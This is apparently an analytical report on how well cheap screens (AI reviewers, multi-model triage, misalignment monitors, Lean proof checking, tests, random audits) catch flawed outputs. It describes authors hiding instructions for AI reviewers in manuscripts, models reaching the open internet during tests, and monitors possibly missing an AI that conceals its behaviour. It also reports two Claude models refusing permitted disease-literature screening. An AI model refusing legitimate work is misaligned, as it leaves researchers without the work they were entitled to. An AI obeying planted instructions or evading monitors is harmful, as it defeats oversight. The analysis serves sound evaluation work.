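The models' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, higher than Huang's estimate of 0.26 to 0.32 for individual human reviewers at NeurIPS. But models can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

We don't know how many good papers the screen rejected, because no expert read the 174 it cut. If the organisers would have accepted 5% of those after a human reading, the screen missed about 9 papers, or 15% of the acceptable ones; at 20%, it missed about 35, or 42%. The acceptance rate among the 79 is also a weak check on the screen, since the AI reviews counted in the final decision too.

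### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI rejected papers after two human reviews in 2021, but it gave its AI reviewer much less power for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, but senior committee members could read them when deciding which papers went on to the second phase.

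The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, so under $23,000 in total. One more human review of each paper would have taken about 46,000 hours, at two hours per review.

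The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher at raising points nobody had considered. They also rated AI reviews as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points).

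Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 21% disagreed. But 49% agreed it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and those who liked the AI reviews may have been more willing to respond. The answers suggest that AI and human reviewers miss different things, in which case using both would catch more than either alone. They can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the AI reviewer never had to decide which papers to stop.

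A journal can also let an AI screen send papers back without letting it reject them. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) proposes a design in which three models score each manuscript and weak ones return to the author for revision. By default, every manuscript that the author does not withdraw eventually reaches a person. Authors can instead agree in advance to let the models reject a paper if two of the three give it a low score on the same criterion. Nobody has tested the design. As a reason for caution, Boos cites a study in which the best of five open models assigned 35% of 200 transplantation manuscripts to the correct quartile of journal quality, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

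### How well a first-pass score predicts decisions

An AI system's score can be tested against reviewers' later decisions if the conference publishes its rejections. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) did this for AIPR, a commercial system that scores manuscripts from 0 to 100, using 300 submissions to ICLR 2026: 150 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 50 accepted as talks (orals). ICLR published its decisions after the training data for AIPR's underlying model ended, so the model could not have memorised them.

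The standard measure of accuracy here is the chance that a random accepted paper scores higher than a random rejected one. It was 0.82 with a cheaper model, GPT-5.4-mini, on all 300 papers, and 0.87 with GPT-5.4 on 100 of them. The next table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| AIPR score | Papers | Rejected by ICLR | Accepted by ICLR | Orals among the accepted |
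|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 59 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 64–66 | 52 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| 67–69 | 56 | 25 | 31 | 9 |
| 70–71 | 49 | 17 | 32 | 9 |
| 72–81 | 84 | 15 | 69 | 28 |

If a conference used this score to reject the lowest band unread, it would lose 6 of the 150 accepted papers, or 4% (the true figure could be from about 2% to 8%). ICLR accepted about 27% of papers rather than half, and at that rate the lowest band would contain about 27% of all submissions. Rejecting the lowest two bands would remove 48% of submissions and lose 12% of the accepted papers.

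AAAI's early rejection in 2021 removed 37% of papers, including an estimated 5% to 15% of the good ones. The AI score looks about as good, at a tiny fraction of the cost. The comparison may slightly favor AAAI's process, because its first two reviews also counted toward the final decisions that defined a good paper.

Two concerns weaken the AI result, though. Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, but the hypotheses were fixed in advance and the data and analysis code are public. AI may also have written some of the reviews used as the human reference, since Boos cites an analysis that judged 21% of the reviews at this conference to be entirely AI-generated. If so, the score was partly predicting the output of other AI models.

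Fifteen rejected papers, a tenth of all those rejected, scored in the top band. The ones Georgantas examined were competently written, but reviewers thought they contributed little. One scored 77, though a reviewer called its method "an arguably trivial combination" of existing techniques. The system also can't detect flaws that appear only when someone reruns an experiment or works through a proof again.

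The system also marked down some papers that ICLR selected for oral presentation. It had usually found a real weakness, such as an overstated theoretical claim, that human reviewers had also noticed but forgave because the contribution was strong.

Georgantas considers this second error minor, because a low score is meant only to prompt a closer look by a person. That holds for a conference with reviewers to spare. If a low score means that nobody reads the paper, this error becomes the serious one. The measurements therefore support using the score to prompt a closer look much better than using it to decide which papers go unread.

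The score is also a poor guide to which good papers are the best. Among accepted papers, its correlation with reviewers' ratings was only 0.11. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) similarly found that none of the models it tested reproduced the difference between human ratings of posters and orals. The models used a narrower part of the scale than people do, and the OpenAI and Claude models rated orals lower than human reviewers did. An AI score is therefore likely to be less useful for finding a few outstanding outputs than its overall accuracy suggests.

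AIPR's instructions run to thousands of words, but a one-paragraph prompt to the same model did almost as well, at 0.80 compared with AIPR's 0.87, a difference that could be due to chance. AIPR's scores were steadier, though steady scores can still be wrong. When each system regraded the same ten papers, AIPR's scores typically varied by 0.7 points and the short prompt's by 2.8. But AIPR used nearly eight times as much text per paper, and averaging eight runs of the short prompt would cut its variation to about 1.0 if the runs' errors are independent.

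### Screening research literature

Medical researchers who write a systematic review try to find every relevant study on a question. They first read thousands of titles and abstracts, then the full text of the articles that seem relevant. Because they record each decision, evaluators can compare an AI's screening decisions with the researchers' on every article, including those the researchers rejected.

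*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) made this comparison with 16,248 articles on seven dangerous diseases. Epidemiologists had already screened the articles. It tested three arrangements with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Recall is the share of relevant articles that the screen keeps, or 1 minus the miss rate.

| First stage (abstracts) | Second stage (full text) | Recall | Miss rate |
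|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 0.81 | 19% |
| People | AI | 0.92 | 8% |
| None | AI | 0.89 | 11% |

Adding an AI first stage nearly doubled the misses, because an article had to pass two AI decisions instead of one, and the first used only its abstract. This supports the earlier worry about screening papers from short summaries.

Skipping the first stage reduced the miss rate from 19% to 11%, but it let through more irrelevant articles. It also increased the running time from 4.2 to 9.6 hours and the cost of converting PDFs to readable text from $37 to $303, which is still very good value where a missed study matters. Using people for the first stage would cost far more, because the reviews had an average of 9,132 abstracts per disease, which would take 76 hours to screen at 30 seconds each.

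The 0.92 overstates the human stage's performance. The epidemiologists' own decisions were the reference standard, so a relevant article that they wrongly dropped at the abstract stage could not count as a miss. The difference between 0.92 and 0.89 is also small, and the margins of error overlapped for most of the diseases.

Over the whole process, including extracting data from the articles, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b had almost the same average performance, but GPT-5.2 cost about $1,350 per disease and gpt-oss-120b about $14. The researchers also tried two Claude models, but both refused the work, probably because their safety filters reacted to the disease terminology. An organisation that screens for dangerous outputs could easily have the same problem. It needs a rule that sends any output the screening model refuses to review to a person, because those outputs may be among the most dangerous.

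A vendor's trial shows how the choice of measure can hide misses. In *WHICH ARTICLES STILL NEED HUMAN EYES?*, Dhas, Govindarajaperumal and colleagues had an AI system score 7,557 articles for relevance from 0 to 10, and assumed that people would check only the highest-scoring ones. Checking 9% to 20% of articles gave an accuracy of 89% to 98%, and checking 37% to 74% gave 99% to 100%. When few articles are relevant, accuracy has the same weakness as the false omission rate, because it barely falls when a relevant article gets a low score and no one checks it.

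### Sending people the disagreements

An organisation can run several models and have people review only the outputs on which the models disagree, rather than trusting one model's score. Witkowski, Martin and colleagues tested this in *MULTI-AI MODEL TRIAGE IN LITERATURE REVIEWS CONCENTRATES HUMAN REVIEW* (2026), using 26,778 records from five literature reviews. When all three models agreed on whether to keep or exclude a record, the system followed that decision. People decided the rest.

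The models agreed on 48% to 79% of the records, depending on the review. In the two reviews with the clearest inclusion criteria, they settled about 60% of the records and the whole process still kept at least 99% of the relevant studies, so a unanimous vote to exclude was nearly always right. In a cancer review where most of their unanimous votes were to include, 38% of the records they unanimously excluded were relevant.

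The researchers also tried a cheaper arrangement, in which a small model checked only the records the main model had excluded. In the reviews where the two models made different mistakes, the small model recovered 60% to 75% of the relevant studies the main model had missed. In a review on chronic liver disease, this raised recall from 0.963 to 0.989. In other reviews, the small model usually repeated the main model's mistakes and recovered only 5% to 26%.

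### When two screens make the same mistakes

Suppose two screens each miss 20% of flawed outputs, and an output escapes only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they always miss the same outputs, the second screen adds nothing and 20% escape. In between, the share that both miss is

m² + c × m × (1 − m),

where m is each screen's miss rate and c is the correlation between their misses. The last column of the table applies this to the 200 flawed outputs in the running example.

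| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Flawed outputs that escape, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 8 |
| 0.24 | 8% | 16 |
| 0.39 | 10% | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 40 |

The two middle values come from measurements of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so, as with the human reviewers who shared biases, the panel was worth fewer independent judges than it had members, in this case only 2.2. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6.

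The nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other sets of items the best single model beat the majority. Many of these items are ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, and the models are no longer among the best, so errors may be more or less correlated for clear-cut flaws and newer models.

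The correlation of 0.24 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Neither choosing models from different developers nor varying the style of the instructions reliably removed the shared errors. Judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so using a different model helps somewhat. But an organisation should measure how often two screens miss the same outputs before treating them as independent.

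Shared errors are harmful when either screen can send an output to an expert. When an output must pass both screens to reach an expert, as in the literature review with two AI stages, overlapping misses mean fewer targets are lost overall. If each screen misses 20% of targets, the two together lose 36% when their misses are independent, but only 20% when they miss the same targets.

A second screen also adds false alarms. In the running example, each screen flags 3.5% of sound outputs. If the experts receive every output flagged by at least one of two independent screens, they get 192 flawed outputs instead of 160, but also 674 sound ones instead of 343. They would have to read 866 outputs in total, and they have time for 500.

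### Polish, familiar style and manipulation

Some shared errors come from AI reviewers' bias towards certain qualities in a paper. In Georgantas's data, the AI's marks for rigour and clarity had a correlation of 0.73, the highest of any pair of qualities. The weak papers with high scores suggest that the model sometimes mistook good writing for good science, though good scientists may also tend to write clearly. At Agents4Science, Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had presented only their positive results.

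How often an AI reviewer praises papers depends heavily on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) searched reviews of ICLR papers for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution". They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. A screen that recommends nearly every paper misses few good ones, but it also lets through nearly all the flawed ones and saves experts almost no time.

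AI reviewers may also favour text written by AI. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three AI reviewers all scored papers written by AI higher than comparable papers written by people. Two people then each judged the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest advantage, about 0.8 points on average. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the AI paper in 10, with three ties. A split of 17 to 10 could easily be chance, and the AI reviewers are most likely to have gone wrong on pairs chosen for the largest gaps. The study is therefore decent evidence that AI reviewers scored AI papers higher, but weak evidence that the higher scores were undeserved.

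AI reviewers' leniency toward weak papers in general could look like favouritism toward AI-written ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers inflated the ratings of weaker papers. If AI-written papers are weaker on average, AI reviewers will overrate them more than other papers, even if the writing style doesn't affect the ratings. The Agents4Science results are weak evidence against favouritism. Papers whose authors reported at least 95% AI work at every stage made up 23% of submissions and 15% of accepted papers, though human experts also helped decide which papers to accept.

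If an organisation's AI systems produce all the outputs, a screening model's bias towards AI text would mostly raise all the scores together. This bias matters more when the same model produces and screens the outputs, because the model is then likely to accept mistakes that it would have made itself.

Some authors try to influence the screen. Boos cites manuscripts from at least 14 institutions in eight countries that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. Agents4Science searched its submissions for such text and found it in two of 253, neither of which it accepted. That count excludes any attempts the search could not recognise. Ananya (2026) is headlined *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Boos's design removes hidden text before any model reads the paper and sends suspected attempts straight to an editor, but it does not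 stop authors from writing in a style the screen is known to reward.

### Monitoring AI systems in use

AI developers screen far more material than any journal does. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). At one minute per transcript, human review would have taken about 4,000 working years.

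OpenAI used an AI monitor to check tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review, and none reached the highest level. Staff therefore received about seven alerts a day, covering at most about one run in 20,000. Many of the alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests.

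The experts in the running example read 5% of outputs, about a thousand times the share in OpenAI's figures. A screen as strict as OpenAI's can still have a low miss rate if serious cases are rare and easy to tell apart from ordinary work, but these figures don't show whether it did. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others. That is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they happen to notice, and those cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

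Anthropic has published an approximate miss rate for a screen that detects misuse by its customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the screen, in which the Claude model that has just answered a user also assesses whether the conversation was harmful. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

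Even at that rate, people would have a lot to read. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would flag 780 of these and about 10,000 others. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 900 hours, and 93% of the conversations would be false alarms. Anthropic's screen therefore gives each conversation a priority score for human review. It misses high-priority cases least often, unlike screen A in the previous section, which missed severe flaws most often.

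The 22% it missed is measured against another AI model, so harmful conversations that both models overlook do not count as misses. Some may well exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A model trying to hide something might also judge its own behaviour poorly, so self-assessment is better suited to catching misuse by users.

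OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the four automated layers that the company now runs, in order, before a human responds: probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. If each layer forwarded 90% of the real cases it received, and cases could reach staff no other way, staff would see 66% of them. Letting a later layer also examine some cases that an earlier one had cleared would reduce that loss.

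Outsiders have had few opportunities to check how well such monitoring works. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers had only the company's internal report to go on, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, and examples left out of the public version of the report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions. The company also plans to give outside evaluators about as much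 access as its own risk assessment teams have.

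## Proof checkers and software tests as screens

Editors, grant panels and AI reviewers estimate quality. Work they score highly is more likely to be good, but some of it is bad. A proof checker, by contrast, is a program that certifies one property of a mathematical proof, that every step follows from the rules of logic. If it accepts a proof and has no bugs, no expert needs to look for a false step. It doesn't assess whether the theorem is new or interesting.

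### What Lean checks

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. In a formal proof, software checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Somebody has to write the proof as code, which used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Authors can now use AI to write formal proofs for ordinary papers, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model.

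Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a definition contradicts itself, nothing satisfies it, and Lean will accept a proof of almost any claim about the things it defines.

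Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. The Xena post describes this as usually easy for a Lean expert, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of code. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, but the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully.

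Checking a proof also requires a computer that can run the code. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Within four days of the release, 14 more had needed repairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes this as normal for research at this level. It puts the computing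 cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, probably less than paying an expert to read one.

About 45% of the papers, or 325, came with some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did, but this is weak evidence that Lean helped. All three withdrawals came from one error, and a paper picked at random would have no Lean code about 55% of the time.

An expert has different work to do on the two kinds of paper.

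| Question | Lean code proves the main theorem | No Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | Compile the code | Read the whole proof |
| Is the theorem the one intended? | Compare the code's statement and definitions with the paper | Read the statement in the paper |
| Is it new and worth knowing? | Judge the paper | Judge the paper |

Some papers are only partly checked. According to the Xena post, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. The code for one of these papers, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture from 1960, proves only Corollary 5.4. An expert can take that corollary as settled and concentrate on the rest of the argument.

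If the same proportion holds for all 325 papers with code, about 280 papers have a certificate for their main theorem and about 440 do not. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to read a full proof and 4 to check a formal statement. Checking all the papers would take about 18,700 hours instead of 28,900, a saving of 35%. Even if checking the statements took no time, the saving would be at most 39%, because the papers without a certificate would still need a full reading.

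Suppose 5% of the 722 proofs, or 36, contain a serious error. If the formal statements are right, all 36 are among the 440 papers without a Lean certificate, so the screen misses none of them. The screen in the running example missed a fifth of the flawed outputs. But Lean raises the share of flawed papers among those sent to experts only from 5% to 8%, compared with a 16-fold rise in the running example. Most papers without a certificate are probably sound, and some may lack one only because OpenAI published before finishing the formal versions.

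Little is publicly known about how mathematicians have divided up the reading. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 188 of the papers, mostly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics. It marks the groups of papers that have a formal proof and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Specialists can use it to find papers in their field and see which proofs need the most checking. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a site where mathematicians can record gaps they find in AI proofs, along with repairs and confirmations, so that others don't repeat the work.

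### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

The strongest attack on this use of Lean is *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026). In 1979, the same two computer scientists and Alan Perlis criticised formal verification, arguing that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton now apply this argument to OpenAI's release. They argue that AI has made proofs almost effortless to produce while human attention is as scarce as ever, and that a company has no right to demand that attention for 722 manuscripts at once.

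DeMillo and Lipton's first objection concerns specification, the translation of a conjecture into code. Euler's formula says that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. Euler had in mind solid shapes without holes, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition that excluded such cases. An AI that gets a definition slightly wrong can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. DeMillo and Lipton say that mathematicians now spend days examining OpenAI's definitions before they can start on the proofs.

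The Xena post largely agrees about the danger and recommends checking the statement first. But a successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right, because many mistakes in a definition would make the theorem false and so unprovable. The post calls the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's version of the classification is correct. A proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

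It also helps to fix the formal statement before any AI tries to prove it, because experts then need to check it only once, however many proofs AI systems produce. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assembled 68 problems for testing AI systems, and 50 of them already had formal statements from a Google project. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem refutes another prediction by DeMillo and Lipton, that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

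The second objection is that somebody must check the checker. DeMillo and Lipton say that to accept a Lean proof, a mathematician must trust the AI's reasoning, the translation into code, the compiler and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Their best evidence is from the summer of 2026, when Lean accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. An independent checker called Nanoda failed to catch them because it shared some of Lean's blind spots. DeMillo and Lipton also fear that one false result in a shared library would let AI systems prove anything.

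Part of this regress disappears because nobody needs to trust the AI's reasoning. A bad argument normally produces code that the kernel rejects. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out that others can export proofs and check them independently. The Nanoda case shows that a second checker helps less if it shares the first one's weaknesses, and the same is true of AI judges that share errors. The danger is greatest when an AI searches hard for anything the kernel will accept, because it may find a bug that no honest mistake would have triggered. But once the developers fix a bug, anyone can rerun the stored proofs, and those that relied on the bug should fail. The withdrawn manuscripts, which DeMillo and Lipton also cite as evidence that the automated process is fragile, had no Lean code, so they don't count against Lean.

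A related complaint is that accepting a proof because Lean has verified it means deferring to authority. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but finds a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for convincing oneself. He is right about what a certificate lacks, but mathematicians have always relied on each other for results they haven't checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that no researcher can personally verify every result.

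DeMillo and Lipton's third objection, about usefulness, would hold even if Lean were perfect. Mathematicians value a proof because they can learn its methods and use them elsewhere. An unreadable proof gives them a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and DeMillo and Lipton put its usefulness at "effectively zero".

That seems too strong. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. AI has now proved the hypothesis, as Braverman notes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), so those results hold outright, whether or not anyone understands the proof. DeMillo and Lipton reply to arguments of this kind that nobody systematically removes the "if" from such results, but anyone who needs the conclusion can now rely on it. A screen needs to provide the same kind of reliable yes or no. András Juhász adds, in Proofs and Prompts'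 *AI and Mathematics* (2026), that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

The objection is much stronger against using Lean to decide which papers deserve attention. A certificate doesn't indicate whether a proof contains a new idea. Trombetti, who values formal verification, thinks that turning fifty pages of AI argument into five that people can learn from is itself an intellectual contribution, but somebody must first choose which fifty pages to work on.

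As a screen, DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI developers pick one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the audience would do the real testing. This would make the producer do the first round of selection, as limits on submissions do. It would also disadvantage a correct and important proof that nobody can yet explain.

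### AI review of mathematics papers

Most mathematics papers have no formal proof, so a cheap check can only estimate whether they are correct. The counterexample search that Gehrunger described for Proofs and Prompts counted smaller problems in arXiv papers as well as the major errors mentioned earlier.

| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
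|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| Gap in the wording, but clear intent | 28% | 22% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Major error | 6% | 1.5% |

With so few recent papers, the true share with major errors could be from about 0.2% to 5%. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%, an increase much too large to be due to chance.

The papers may have improved less than the figures suggest. If authors run a similar model before posting, they fix the errors it can find and leave the ones it can't. Suppose 12 papers in 100 contain a major error and the model can find half of them. Before authors use the model, the study finds 6. Afterwards it finds none, although 6 remain, so the measured rate drops to zero when the true rate has only halved. A screen therefore becomes a worse measure of quality once the people whose work it screens start using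 it themselves.

AI reviewers may be quite reliable when they flag a mistake. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. But this result doesn't show whether the AI missed mistakes in the other papers. Agreement among several models doesn't guarantee that an argument is correct either. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, gives promising arguments to two or three other models and finds their objections useful, but doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter, because the models' errors are not independent.

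### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected result for that input. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, twenty randomly chosen tests will all miss it 98% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires about 3,000 tests.

Programmers usually write few tests, and they don't choose them at random. Kreinin (2026), in *Unit tests mark territory more than squash bugs*, argues from experience that unit tests, which check one component at a time, rarely find difficult bugs. Many such bugs come from interactions between components, and others appear only for unusual combinations of inputs. Chip designers often generate random inputs instead, which forces them to work out how to recognise a correct result. Kreinin says software developers typically run the program and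 record its output as the right answer. Such a test can detect later changes, but any bug in the original output becomes part of the expected answer.

The same problem arises when one AI writes both the code and the tests. If it misunderstands the task, it will probably build the misunderstanding into both, and every test will pass. A reviewer should therefore read the tests before the code, much as an expert reads a formal statement before relying on its proof, and check which cases the tests leave out.

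Programmers can also prove that a program meets its specification. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the growing interest in such proofs mainly to AI, which writes code that people don't fully understand but also makes verification faster and easier. The programming language can enforce rules that apply to every program, such as using memory safely. Other rules are specific to one program, such as the example in *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) that each voter may vote only once. Someone has to think of these rules and write them down, because a proof covers only the rules in the specification.

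## Auditing the outputs no expert has read

Most screens come without proof of what they catch, so an organisation has to measure what they miss. It can't do this from its ordinary records if experts read only what the screen flags. In the running example, those records would contain 160 flawed outputs and 343 false alarms, but none of the 40 flawed outputs among the 9,497 that nobody read. Calculating a screen's accuracy from such records produces an error called verification bias.

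### How a worse screen can look better

Suppose an update leaves the screen unable to detect one kind of flaw. Before the update, it flagged 60 outputs with this kind of flaw each week, along with 240 sound ones that resembled them.

| | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 503 | 203 |
| Flawed outputs among them | 160 | 100 |
| False alarms | 343 | 103 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 49% |
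| Flawed outputs missed (not in the records) | 40 | 100 |

The miss rate has risen from 20% to 50%, yet every figure in the records seems to have improved. Experts see fewer false alarms, and the AI systems look safer because recorded flaws have fallen.

Medical researchers have the same problem with programs that search health records for patients with a particular condition. They often check the charts of everyone the program flags but only a few of the others. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) simulated 162 versions of this situation. Treating the checked charts as the whole set overstated the share of cases the program caught by 13 percentage points on average. It also understated the program's overall accuracy by 22 points, because false alarms made up too much of the sample.

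The proposed remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged charts and scale up the number of missed cases found. If the sample covers one chart in 20, each missed case in it counts as 20 in the estimate for all unflagged charts.

The researchers tested this on breast cancer patients at Duke University, where reviewers had read every chart, so the true catch rate was known. Of 108 patients whose cancer returned within three years, the program had caught 68 and missed 40. The researchers then drew 500 samples of 125 unflagged charts each. The estimates averaged close to the true catch rate of 63%, which shows that a random audit removes the bias, but 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%, so a single audit this small can still be far off.

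### What an audit with no finds can rule out

In the running example, a random audit of 300 unread outputs would contain 1.3 flawed ones on average. Experts would find no flawed outputs about 28% of the time if they recognised every flaw they read, and 32% of the time if they recognised only 90%.

A simple rule gives the highest flaw rate that is still plausible after an audit finds nothing. If a share p of the unread outputs is flawed, the chance that n random readings all find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% satisfies

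(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By statisticians' rule of three, finding no flaws in 300 readings means the flaw rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 95 flawed outputs in the unread pile. The screen caught 160 flawed outputs, so its miss rate could be as high as 37%. Tang and colleagues use an exact formula with a stricter cutoff, 2.5% instead of 5%, which would allow up to 114 flawed outputs.

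| Outputs audited at random | Chance of finding no flaws | Highest plausible number of flaws if none are found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 570 |
| 300 | 28% | 95 |
| 700 | 5% | 41 |

The audit of 300 would take 300 of the week's 500 expert readings. The experts would leave 303 flagged outputs unread, about 96 of them flawed, and would find about one flaw in the audit. An audit of 50 would leave only 17 flagged flaws unread, but a single week's result would be nearly useless, because a clean audit of 50 allows for up to 570 flaws in the pile, and even a screen that chose at random would leave only about 190.

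Small audits become useful when an organisation combines their results. Auditors who read 50 outputs a week for a year would find about 11 flaws, enough to estimate that the screen misses between roughly 20 and 72 a week. The estimate assumes that the screen and the AI systems stay the same all year, which is unlikely while developers release new models every few months.

Rarer flaws need larger audits. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 test runs of a model typically produce no failures, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate (0.15% by the rule of three) but not the rate itself. Halving the failure rate doubles the number of runs someone has to check for the same relative precision. Researchers can avoid this by measuring failures in a less safe variant of the model, where failures are common, and extrapolating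 back. That requires generating new outputs, so an organisation auditing a fixed set can't do it.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. No method can detect miscalibration when the audit size multiplied by the error rate is below about 1. The proof doesn't cover counts of misses, but the same threshold is a sensible minimum for them. In the running example, that minimum is 237 readings, and an audit of that size still has a 37% chance of finding no misses.

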